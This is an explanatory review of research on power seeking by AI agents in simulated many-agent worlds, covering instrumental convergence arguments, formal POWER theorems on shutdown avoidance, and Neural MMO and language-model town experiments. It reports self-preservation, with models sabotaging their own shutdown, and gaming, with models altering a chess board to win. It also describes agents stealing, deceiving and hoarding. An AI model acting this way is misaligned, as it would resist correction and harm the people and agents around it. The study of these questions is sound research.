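# Power seeking in simulated many-agent worlds: what the experiments show

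## What these worlds are and what counts as power seeking

A many-agent simulation is a computer program that runs a small artificial world in which several AI agents act at the same time. An agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes the result. Some of these worlds are survival games in which small neural networks learn to forage and fight. Others are towns in which commercial language models hold jobs, trade, message each other and vote. Researchers use these worlds to study cooperation, competition and how social norms form. They also look for power seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, position or influence over others beyond what the agent needs for its assigned task.

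### The worry behind the experiments

The interest in power comes from an argument about goals, which Omohundro (2016) illustrates with a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when turned off. This is true even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The robot also needs computing power to run and, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it would come to pursue both computing power and money.

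Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things whatever they ultimately want, because those things help with many different final goals in many situations. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Two examples are staying in existence and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as it gave up nothing that mattered to get those resources.

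That power would be useful does not mean that agents will go after it, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, insists on keeping the two claims apart. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law count as well. A further step again is the claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but warns that it may predict little, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. (Other researchers have tried to put a number on power,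 with a measure called POWER that averages how well an agent could do from a given state over many possible goals.)

Experiments can help show whether agents seek power when it is within reach. The most direct experiment would give a capable system real money, real servers and real people to influence, but if the worry is justified, this would cause harm that nobody could undo. If we instead waited to see what happens in ordinary use, any harm would fall on real users. The argument for catastrophic risk, as Tarsney reconstructs it, assumes that developers would find it hard to be very confident before deployment that they had trained such a tendency away. Tarsney does not endorse that premise and considers it unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard. The stakes outside the laboratory are rising. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that language-model agents now routinely reach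 file systems, online services and, increasingly, payment systems, while most research on how such agents sustain themselves has taken place in simple, bounded worlds.

In a simulation, researchers can log every act, stop the run, and restart it with one thing changed. They can also add rivals, whose effect on power seeking can't be tested with a single agent. Bostrom noted that an agent competing with others of similar power may find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile, and that such strategic complications were not yet well understood.

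### The parts of a simulated world

What an agent can do to gain power depends on the design of its world. The most important features are the resources, the actions the rules permit, the reward or prompt that gives agents a goal, the agents' memory, the number of agents, and the length of the run.

Three examples show how much these worlds vary. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a foraging and combat game modelled on massively multiplayer online games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents Melting Pot, a test suite of 21 small games. Many of them are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose residents are language models.

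| Part | Neural MMO | Melting Pot | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Food that runs out and regrows slowly; unlimited water | Depends on the game: apples, berries, territory | Energy, which drains constantly, and credits that pay for recharging it |
| Permitted actions | One step and one attack per tick of the game clock | Moving and turning, plus actions specific to each game | More than 120 tools, from voting and blogging to theft and arson |
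| Reward or prompt | Reward of 1 for every tick alive | Individual reward set by each game's rules | A prompt with a role, personal needs, rules and a broad life goal |
| Memory | None from one tick to the next | A network that carries information from step to step | A log of events, a diary and a record of relationships |
| Number of agents | Up to 128 at once | 2 to 16 | 10 |
| Run length | World continues as agents die and new ones arrive | Usually 1,000 steps, then a reset | 15 days |

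Each part can make power seeking easy, pointless or impossible. In Neural MMO, an agent starts with 32 units each of food and water and uses one of each per tick. If it finds nothing, it dies after about 37 ticks. A forest tile yields 5 units of food, then has a 2.5 percent chance per tick of growing back, so the average wait is 40 ticks. This scarcity is a setting in a configuration file, which a researcher could easily change. The combat rules matter just as much, because every point of damage moves a point of food and a point of water from the victim to the attacker. In Emergence World, residents start with three credits each, and the stealing tool takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten.

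Memory and run length have less obvious effects. An agent that forgets every encounter cannot hold a grudge, repay a favour or keep to a bargain. Storing food is useful only if the run lasts long enough for an agent to need it. Much of the interest is therefore in persistent worlds, where the state of the world, and often the agents' memories, carry over through a long run.

### Two kinds of agent

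A trained agent is controlled by a neural network that learned its behaviour in the simulated world through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. On each tick in Neural MMO, the agent receives a description of the 15-by-15 square of tiles around it, including the health, food and water of any agents there. Its network turns this into probabilities for five movement options (four directions or staying put) and three attack styles, and the agent draws one of each. The program applies the rules, updates everyone's health and supplies, removes the dead and gives each survivor a reward of 1. Once there is enough experience to learn from, a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that preceded more reward more likely, and the process repeats.

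The algorithm tries to raise the discounted sum of rewards, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is 0.99. A tick of life a hundred ticks ahead therefore counts a little over a third as much as one now. Nobody tells the agent that food is good or that other agents are dangerous. Leibo and colleagues likewise left their agents to discover the rules by exploring, and gave each one a billion steps to do so.

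A language-model agent, by contrast, uses a general-purpose model that chooses actions by reading a text description of the world, usually without having been trained in that world. Software called a harness gives the model memory, tools and observations, and runs it in a loop. In Emergence World, the harness writes a new prompt at the start of each turn with the time and weather, the other residents, and the agent's role, personality, relationships, memories, energy level and credit balance. The model answers with a tool call, such as walking to the town hall or sending a message. The harness checks whether the rules allow the action (for example, agents can't vote from home), carries it out or blocks it, and records the result. The model keeps calling tools one at a time until it calls the one that ends its turn. Its network never changes, so anything it has learned by day ten is text that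 the harness stored and put back in its prompt.

The two kinds of agent give different evidence. A trained agent starts out knowing nothing about money, war or kings. If it ends up attacking its neighbours, the likely reason is that attacking, or something associated with it, brought more reward in that world. This is good evidence about what a world's incentives favour and what a learning process will find there, but poor evidence about commercial AI systems. The Neural MMO networks, for example, have 50,000 to 100,000 parameters and can only move and attack. A language-model agent starts with habits learned from an enormous body of human writing and from its developer's later training. It is much closer to the systems people use, but its behaviour is harder to explain because the experimenter did not watch those habits form.

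### Four behaviours and their signs

Akkil and colleagues defined hoarding for their automated classifier as "accumulating far beyond need while others lack". By this definition, an agent with a large surplus is not hoarding if everyone else has enough. Hoarding shows up in a record of holdings when one agent has more than it could use before the run ends while another runs out. Single actions do not reveal this. The classifier, a language model that read the agents' actions in batches of 50, flagged no hoarding in any of their worlds, and Akkil and colleagues concluded that it could not reliably detect hoarding from so little context. A common summary of holdings is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and approaches 1 when one holds everything. However, it measures inequality, which luck or skill can produce without anyone hoarding.

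A dominance hierarchy is a stable ranking in which the same agents keep getting their way and the same others keep giving way. The evidence for one is a repeated, one-sided pattern rather than a single fight. For example, A repeatedly displaces B from the food, and B learns to leave when A arrives. In a simulated town, one resident's proposals may keep passing while everybody else's fail. A mayor whom the designers appointed is weak evidence of a hierarchy. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates simulations with assigned roles from open-ended ones, where any order has to emerge. It also urges caution with concepts borrowed from human life, and hierarchy is one of these.

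Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of others. In a market, the usual sign is a price that stays above the competitive level, although sellers can arrive at high prices without any agreement. A town's records can provide stronger evidence. Akkil and colleagues counted a vote as bought only if they could match an explicit offer, a transfer of credits and the promised vote on the buyer's own proposal.

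Exploitation is gaining at another agent's expense by using its weakness, ignorance or work. Theft is the clearest case, and the log records it. Deception takes more checking. For example, a resident of Emergence World begs for credits and claims to have none, but the ledger shows a balance. In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot games, berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and a player exploits the others by only harvesting and leaving the cleaning to them.

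None of these signs shows that an agent went beyond what its task needed, and in many worlds it is hard to tell how much the task needs. An agent whose only task is to stay alive can always use a little more food. The residents of Emergence World have the goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", which also has no upper limit. Laboratory tests with a single AI system often use clearer signs, such as the system breaking an instruction or a rule of a game. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) lists models that sabotage their own shutdown and models that alter the board to beat a stronger chess program. In simulated societies, power mostly means power over other agents, and an agent may be able to take it without breaking any rule.

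### Four sources of the same act

Suppose an agent in a simulated village eats one loaf of bread a day. The run has ten days left, the agent has two hundred loaves in store, and its neighbours are hungry. This is hoarding by any of the definitions above, and it could have come about in four ways.

The designers may have rewarded the agent for gathering loaves. If it earned a point for each one, with no upper limit, then gathering two hundred was simply a way to get a good score.

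An agent may also seek power because someone asked it to in the prompt, even if indirectly. In Emergence World, the role text for the "resource strategist" includes advice to use resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Every resident's prompt also lists asserting social dominance as one way to restore a need called Influence, followed by a warning that physical violence is criminal. An agent that acts on such lines is at least partly following instructions.

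A third possibility is that the model is imitating stories. The prompt may not mention storing food, but many stories involve a village, a harvest and a hard winter, and some of them include a miser. A language model learned to write by continuing human text, so it may store food because it is continuing that kind of story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a model is told to play a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. If the model then lies, it may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be playing a character who lies, without intending to make anyone believe anything.

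Finally, the agent may have reasoned that bread would help it achieve a different goal. For example, if its task is to get the village council to approve a bridge, hungry neighbours may trade their votes for bread. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts only this fourth case, which looks the same from the outside as the other three.

Researchers can distinguish these explanations for storing bread by changing one thing and running the world again. They can cap the points for bread, delete the suggestive line from the prompt, or replace the village and its loaves with a spreadsheet of numbered tokens. To test whether an agent stores bread to win votes, as the bridge-builder does, they can make bread useless for winning votes and see whether the agent still stores it.

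Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did something close to this with single agents. They gave ten language models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving another team's budget. Two versions of each task permitted the shortcut, but it helped in only one of them. The models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. Usefulness therefore made a difference with permission held fixed, which imitation alone would not easily explain. However, the tasks involved no other agents and no long-running memory, and an effect of usefulness within one task does not show that agents with many different goals converge on the same means. Showing that would require giving the villagers different projects, such as a bridge and a festival, and finding that they all fill their barns.

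*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out that what a language model writes does not establish that it holds a corresponding internal goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts. The model may also guess from its instructions what the experiment is meant to test.

The list is shorter for trained agents, because they have no prompt to obey and have read no stories. Only reward and means remain, and the two are hard to separate. Neural MMO rewards an agent only for staying alive, not for gathering food, so an agent that gathers food has learned a means to an end. The network is probably too small to have worked this out itself, and the training process found it over a great many short lives in a world where agents without food die.

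## A formal measure of power and how other agents change it

Food that keeps an agent alive gives it power in a fuller sense if the food would also help with many other goals, including ones the agent does not have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a number called POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

They work with a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a next state (sometimes with an element of chance), and each state carries a reward. The POWER of a state s is then

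POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, which gives every state a reward and represents one possible goal. V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of reward that an agent with that goal could collect from s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.1 an agent cares about little beyond its next step or two, while at 0.99 it looks hundreds of steps ahead. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

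Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with three doors, each leading to a room that it can never leave. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A perfect agent walks into the best room and collects its reward at every later step, so V* − R(s) equals γ/(1 − γ) times the best room's reward. The scaling factor cancels that fraction, so POWER is the average reward of the best room. With n rooms this is n/(n + 1), so three rooms give 3/4, two give 2/3 and one gives 1/2. If somebody locks one of the three doors, the agent's POWER falls by 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. Locking another lowers it by a further 1/6.

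The 1/12 loss is an average over two cases. Two times in three, the locked room was not the best one and the agent loses nothing. One time in three it was the best, and the agent loses 1/4 on average. POWER measures how good a position is for someone who doesn't yet know the goal. An agent that already knows which room it wants has no reason to keep the other doors unlocked.

### What the theorems prove

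An action is called power-seeking if it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative does. Turner and colleagues studied how often such actions are optimal by counting the ways of assigning values to outcomes that favor them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with a simplified game of Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six different orders. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

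In the theorems, "most reward functions" means most of the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, not most of the goals a developer is likely to choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice.

The basic result compares two states, A and B. If the futures available from A include a relabelled copy of those available from B, then A has at least as much POWER as B for most reward functions. A similar result holds for actions. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region behind another action, and the agent can't reach either region in any other way. Entering the larger region is then optimal for at least as many shuffles of the rewards as entering the smaller one. This kind of symmetry is easier to find when the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. Optimal agents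 then tend not to end up in any particular state for good. Models usually represent being switched off as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it.

The assumptions are strict. The world has finitely many states, and the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries needed for the general result are hard to satisfy. They also give an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions, so the choice that leads to more POWER isn't always the one that is usually optimal.

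Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also say there is no formal understanding of when POWER-seeking disempowers others.

### Adding a second agent

A second agent in the hallway now chooses a room before the first agent does, and the two cannot share. If their tastes are unrelated, the first agent loses 1/12 on average, as it did with the locked door. If both rank the rooms identically, the second agent always takes the best one. The first agent gets the second best, worth 1/2 on average, and loses 1/4. If they rank the rooms in opposite orders, the second agent takes the room the first agent likes least, and the first agent loses nothing.

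Agreement makes these two agents rivals because each wants the room for itself. They have the same taste but different goals, like two villagers who each want the last loaf. If both only wanted somebody to be in the best room, they would share a goal, like two villagers who want the whole village fed, and agreement would make them allies.

Extending POWER to several agents takes some care, because how well one agent can do depends on what the others do. One could assume that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, where each plays a best reply to the others, but a game can have several equilibria, and these may give different values of POWER.

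Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, instead fixes the other players' strategies and defines a player's power as the best average reward it could get in response. The main theorem is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium. In chess, for example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, two beginners each have a power of about 1, since perfect play from either side would beat the other. Their powers add up to about 2, although their rewards add up to 0. As both improve, the sum of their powers falls towards 0 because each has fewer of the other's mistakes to exploit.

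Among strong players in a constant-sum game, one player's gain in power has to be another's loss. But these games assume complete conflict, unlike a town where trade makes everyone richer. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a partial result that power is not scarce in the same way when players have identical rewards. A general link between agreement and scarcity remains a hypothesis.

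Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, explored cases between these extremes with computed examples. They placed two agents on a small board of cells called a gridworld. Agent H represents a human and Agent A represents a powerful AI. H first learns the best way to act for each of many reward functions while A moves at random. The researchers then freeze H's behaviour and train A to do as well as it can against it, again for many reward functions. They then calculate how much future reward each agent can expect from every pair of positions, averaged over all those reward functions. This order reflects an assumption that the AI learns so fast that the human's behaviour is effectively fixed. H therefore keeps the behaviour it learned before A was pursuing any goal.

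To see whether the agents' interests clash, Harris and Suo correlated H's POWER with A's across all pairs of positions. With identical goals, the correlation was exactly 1. On a 3-by-3 board, H even had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions swapped (0.914), because A was more capable and wanted the same result. With unrelated goals, the correlation was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. When they mixed the two cases, the correlation between the agents' POWERs stayed negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, although that threshold depends on how the cases are mixed.

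The next experiment moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells and kept their goals unrelated. It varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could block each other.

| Planning horizon | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. Between far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. A had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H had much less when it stood in that corridor. The advantage of trapping H appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

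Agents who can walk through each other still come into conflict because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every pair of positions, so whenever A moves, the rewards available to H all change. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, neither one's position would have affected the other, and the correlation in the first column would have been zero. That part of the conflict therefore comes from how the researchers drew the goals. The corridor is better evidence because its mechanism is visible and easy to imagine elsewhere. Harris and Suo describe the work as a set of existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. It also measures where the agents' interests clash, not how often they act on the clash.

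### The objection from optimality

Training rarely produces optimal behaviour, and developers don't choose goals at random, so *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) limits its prediction to learned behaviour insofar as it optimises the reward used in training. Turner has since argued that reward changes the network during training but is not what the trained network optimises, and that what the network does in an unfamiliar situation is a separate question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this caution and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

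Turner and Tadepalli reply that the argument doesn't require optimality, only a decision procedure that can be redirected by changing its settings, a property they call retargetability. Suppose that for every setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost, there are n different swaps that send him to a fruit instead, and that no two of these swaps produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost. This result covers perfect maximisers and many imperfect procedures, but not one that sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever its settings.

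An agent can "tend to seek power" in this sense without any motive. For example, an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three, because two of the outcomes involve surviving.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the complaint about random goals. They start from CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "get the coin" and "get to the end" had fitted everything the agent had seen. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal chosen at random from those that fit its training, then meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not determine the rewards of the new states, so swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another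 new state gives a goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, and it values the future enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is three quarters when n is 3.

The result also assumes that the agent learned a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the most doubtful. Thorstad, writing about the original theorems, argues that we can learn little about how a given agent will behave from counting shuffled goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

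Thorstad also proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either Dreamland is an easy safety measure, or a sensible agent would see that it is much the same as being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do. This is awkward for anyone who runs simulations, because programmers largely decide how many states a world has and which of them count as different.

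The replies show that an agent can seek power without optimising perfectly, but they don't show how likely a particular system is to have a goal that favours power seeking. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which suggests studying worlds where one agent could take over.

### What a simulation would have to record

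To test the theory in a simulated village, a researcher would need to run experiments as well as record who owns what. Suppose an agent has just taken over the granary. The researcher saves the village's state, makes a copy in which the agent doesn't hold the granary, and runs both versions many times. Each run gives the agent a different goal, including some that have nothing to do with food. The difference in the agent's average success between the two versions estimates how much POWER the granary brings. Repeating this for the neighbours shows whether they lost any.

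To measure whether agents seek that POWER, experimenters must separately record how often agents with different goals try to take the granary when they can, and how often an agent that acts at random ends up with it. As with the bread stored to win votes, the goals should include some for which the granary is useless.

Exact calculation is possible only in tiny worlds. Two agents in Harris and Suo's maze have 961 possible pairs of positions, but ten agents would have more than 800 trillion arrangements, not counting the additional states created when agents pick up loaves. In a larger world, researchers would have to replace V* with the best result that any available agent can achieve, which may be well below what perfect play would achieve.

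In their standard form, the well-known worlds provide only part of what is needed to calculate POWER. Neural MMO gives every agent the same reward for staying alive, so its records can show that food helps with survival but not that it helps with many goals. Switching games in Melting Pot changes both the goal and the world. The residents of Emergence World share one broad life goal, and giving one of them a different role also changes its personality and advice. Researchers could vary the goals in all three worlds by rewriting a reward or a prompt. Without that change, they can use the records to calculate a Gini coefficient but not POWER.

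## Neural MMO: trained agents competing for food and territory

Suarez and colleagues at OpenAI released Neural MMO in 2019, and researchers have since expanded it several times and held four competitions on it. Every agent in the original version has the same goal, which makes it well suited to showing how behaviour changes as more agents have to live off the same land.

### One tick in the world

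The map is a grid of tiles. Agents can walk on grass and forest but not on stone or water. A new agent appears at the edge of the map with some food, water and health. It eats by stepping onto a forest tile, which stays bare until it regrows, and it drinks by standing next to water. An agent that runs out of food or water starts to lose health.

An agent moves and attacks once per tick, using one of three attack styles. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the magic attack does less damage than the other two but temporarily freezes its target, so a weak fighter can use it to stop a pursuer. Attackers also take their victims' supplies, which makes fighting a second way to get food, but the 2019 agents received no extra reward for eating, exploring or killing.

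The number of neighbours in view keeps changing, but the 2019 network needed a fixed-length input, so it combined all the neighbours into one summary by taking the maximum across them. This made it harder for the network to tell individual neighbours apart, which matters for any claim that agents track rank or hold grudges.

Agents are divided into populations, and all members of a population share one network, so they learn together and behave by the same rules. The populations' networks have the same design but learn separately. Each agent's reward depends only on its own survival, so a population is more like a species than a team. The world does not reset during training, and each network has to keep adapting to rivals that are also learning.

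### More rivals, more ground covered

In the 2019 experiments, Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds capped at 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents at a time. They then put agents from differently sized worlds into a shared world for a tournament, an idea borrowed from commercial online games, whose operators sometimes merge servers. They also varied the size of the shared world. They report that agents trained in larger settings consistently outperformed those trained in smaller ones.

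However, the worlds compared in the tournaments differed in both the number of agents and the number of populations. The worlds with 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents had 1, 2, 4 and 8 populations respectively, so a full world always had about 16 agents per network. The advantage of the larger worlds is therefore unlikely to come from each network having more agents to learn from. It could come from the crowding or from the greater variety of opponents, but the tournament results don't separate the two effects.

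Suarez and colleagues also found that agents covered more of the map as the maximum number of agents rose, although the trend was weaker on randomly generated maps. As the number of populations rose, the populations separated and foraged in different areas, which Suarez and colleagues call niche formation. They argue that an agent cannot out-compete members of its own population, because any improvement in their shared network improves all of them equally, so it does better somewhere with enough food for its whole population and few outsiders.

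Two years later, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test of crowding in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*. They switched combat off and trained agents for one day with population caps of 4, 32 and 256. Agents from small populations only foraged close to where they had appeared, while those from larger populations learned to range over the whole map. When the researchers put agents from small populations into a more crowded world, many starved and average lifetimes fell. Because there was no combat, the agents can't have spread out to escape attack. But learning was unstable in the small populations, so poor training may explain some of the difference.

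The proposed mechanism depends on how much forest each agent needs. A forest tile yields 5 units of food and takes an average of 40 ticks to regrow, so even an agent that harvests every tile the moment it regrows needs about 8 tiles. Sixteen agents therefore need about 128 tiles, and 128 agents need about 1,024. If the forest near the edge can feed 16 agents but not 128, an agent in the 16-agent world gains nothing by leaving, while one that stays in the 128-agent world arrives at tiles that others have just stripped. A new agent can walk for about 30 ticks before it has to eat, and if it finds untouched forest in that time, it will outlive those that stayed. Training then makes the choices that led it there more likely.

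Land far from the edge is thus worth reaching only because other agents are eating the food nearby, and the agents value it only as a means of staying alive. This gives some support to Bostrom's point that competitors change which resources are worth pursuing, though he was considering cases in which pursuing them might not be worthwhile, and here competition makes new land more attractive.

The networks provide further evidence that agents respond to each other. Each network includes a value function, which estimates the agent's future reward. Suarez and colleagues fixed an agent in the centre of a hypothetical patch of map, placed a second agent on each visible tile in turn, and recorded the estimate. After a few minutes of training, the foraging agents' estimates formed a bull's-eye pattern, indicating that they had learned to avoid other agents. Agents that could fight learned instead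 to value the distances and angles from which their attacks were effective.

### From survival to jobs and trade

The 2020 version added skills that improve with use. Practice at foraging lets an agent gather and carry more, and practice at fighting makes its attacks more accurate and damaging. Suarez and colleagues wrote that skilled fighters "can assert map control" by claiming rich regions for themselves. This describes what the rules allow, and the 2021 paper repeats it but gives no measurement of how often it happens. The rules also limit this control. On one map, nobody may attack an agent that has just arrived. On another, agents may attack only those close to their own level, within a fixed limit, which keeps the strongest from preying on the weakest.

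By 2021 the world also contained scripted computer-controlled characters, and agents could win armour by defeating some of them. Suarez and colleagues trained up to 256 agents on maps of 128 by 128 tiles. The agents received a penalty of 1 for dying and no other reward, so they were not directly rewarded for fighting or gaining armour. They first learned to forage and explore, then to fight each other, and finally to target the passive scripted characters, which don't fight back and give experience and equipment.

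Trained agents that could only forage lived for 132 ticks on average, while those that could also fight lived for 52 and killed one other agent each. On maps of 1,024 by 1,024 tiles, the foragers lived for 356 ticks and the fighters for 57. Suarez and colleagues explain that learning to fight makes agents more capable but also makes the world more dangerous for everyone in it. This looks like a social dilemma, but showing that it is one would require putting a peaceful agent among fighters and finding that it does even worse than they do.

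The next additions were jobs and a market. *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO* (Suarez and Isola) describes eight professions, each of which makes items that others need but cannot make. Suárez, Isola and colleagues then rewrote the platform around a system of tasks in *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023). A researcher defines a task by writing a condition that the program can check, such as whether an agent owns a full set of equipment of a given level. The program scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1, and the researcher can reward any increase.

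The table shows how the goals changed along with the rules.

| Setting | What agents could do | What earned reward or points |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, 2019 | Forage and fight | Each tick alive |
| Baseline agents, 2021 | Also gain skills and armour | A penalty for dying |
| IJCAI competition, 2022 | The same, in teams of eight | Exploring, foraging skill, equipment and kills |
| NeurIPS competition, 2022 | Also trade | Survival rank and final blows |
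| NeurIPS competition, 2023 | Also pursue individual tasks | Tasks completed |

### What the competition entries did

Two AI research conferences, IJCAI and NeurIPS, each hosted a Neural MMO competition in 2022. In the IJCAI competition, 16 teams of eight agents shared a map for 1,024 time steps. A team could earn up to 21 points for each of four achievements. Six kills earned the top score for fighting, and further kills added no points.

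*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared four entries with nearly the same total score, about 69 out of a possible 84. One did very well on kills but had poor equipment, so its main tactic was evidently to kill other teams' agents. Another did well on foraging and equipment by making better use of the land. Aggression was therefore one of several workable strategies in this world. The winning entry, passerby, was more cautious against strong opponents, exploring much less than it did against weak ones. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, agents ranged further when they had more rivals.

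Some of this behaviour was programmed rather than learned. The five best entries ranged from fully trained networks to hand-written rules, so an aggressive team may be following an explicit instruction to attack. A team's agents also shared their observations and acted under a single controller, so their cooperation is closer to one player moving eight pieces than to an agreement between separate agents.

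In the NeurIPS competition later that year, 16 teams of eight earned points for how long they survived relative to other teams, and half a point for each final blow. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) contrasts an aggressive winner, realikun, with more cautious entries from doublez and passerby. Agents also used the market, keeping some items and listing others for sale, but they mostly did without the game's economy of interdependent professions. Suárez and colleagues report that even the best entries did not learn to use all the game's systems, and that team members specialised little. They blame the broad goal of survival, which tends to let one strategy dominate.

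In the 2023 competition, each agent received its own task, such as reaching a place, gaining a skill, defeating other agents or making money in the market. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that the best entry completed about 25 percent of its tasks when it shared the world with other entries, but only 17 percent when it controlled all 128 agents. They attribute the drop to stronger opposition, since every rival was then as good as the agent itself.

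The winners' descriptions of their methods show why it is risky to infer motives from the agents' behaviour. Both joint winners removed the actions for giving away items and gold, because teamwork didn't count and giving rarely helped. An observer who saw these agents keep everything would be seeing the result of that engineering decision. One of the two also added a reward for gaining gold, to discourage useless purchases, and another for inflicting damage. The third-placed entrant rewarded agents with 0.00056 for a kill and 0.03 for a gift, more than fifty times as much. Another entrant meant to penalise death, but a coding error gave agents a small reward for dying.

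### Recent work on the platform

Newer research has mostly used Neural MMO for other purposes. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) turns it into a set of smaller games to test whether one network can play several. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version without combat to design fairer maps.

Training runs have grown much larger since 2021, when a run of a billion observations (about 19 years of play) took a few days on one graphics card. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports a run of 640 billion steps on Neural MMO 3 (roughly 12,000 years of play) in 80 hours on six cards. The paper is about speed and does not describe how those agents treated each other.

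*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding agents for their genetic relatives' success as well as their own, and names Neural MMO as the place to test whether this leads to more complex social strategies. The experiments completed so far used simpler networks of fixed neighbours.

### Which of the four behaviours appeared

Exploitation is the closest to being measured directly, because agents can take each other's food by force and the 2021 results include the number of kills. They don't include the amount of supplies taken or whether strong agents targeted weak ones. The scripted fighter that Suarez and colleagues used for comparison attacks agents it estimates to be weaker and runs from stronger ones, but only because its programmers wrote that rule.

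Hoarding is hard to find in Neural MMO because an agent can carry only a limited amount of food and water, so it can't build up a store while its neighbours starve. Gold and equipment are better candidates for hoarding, but in the competitions agents were often told to get them or rewarded for them in training. Collecting gold would be stronger evidence of hoarding if the agent's task were to reach the far side of the map, its training had never rewarded gold, and it kept collecting after it had enough to buy whatever the journey required.

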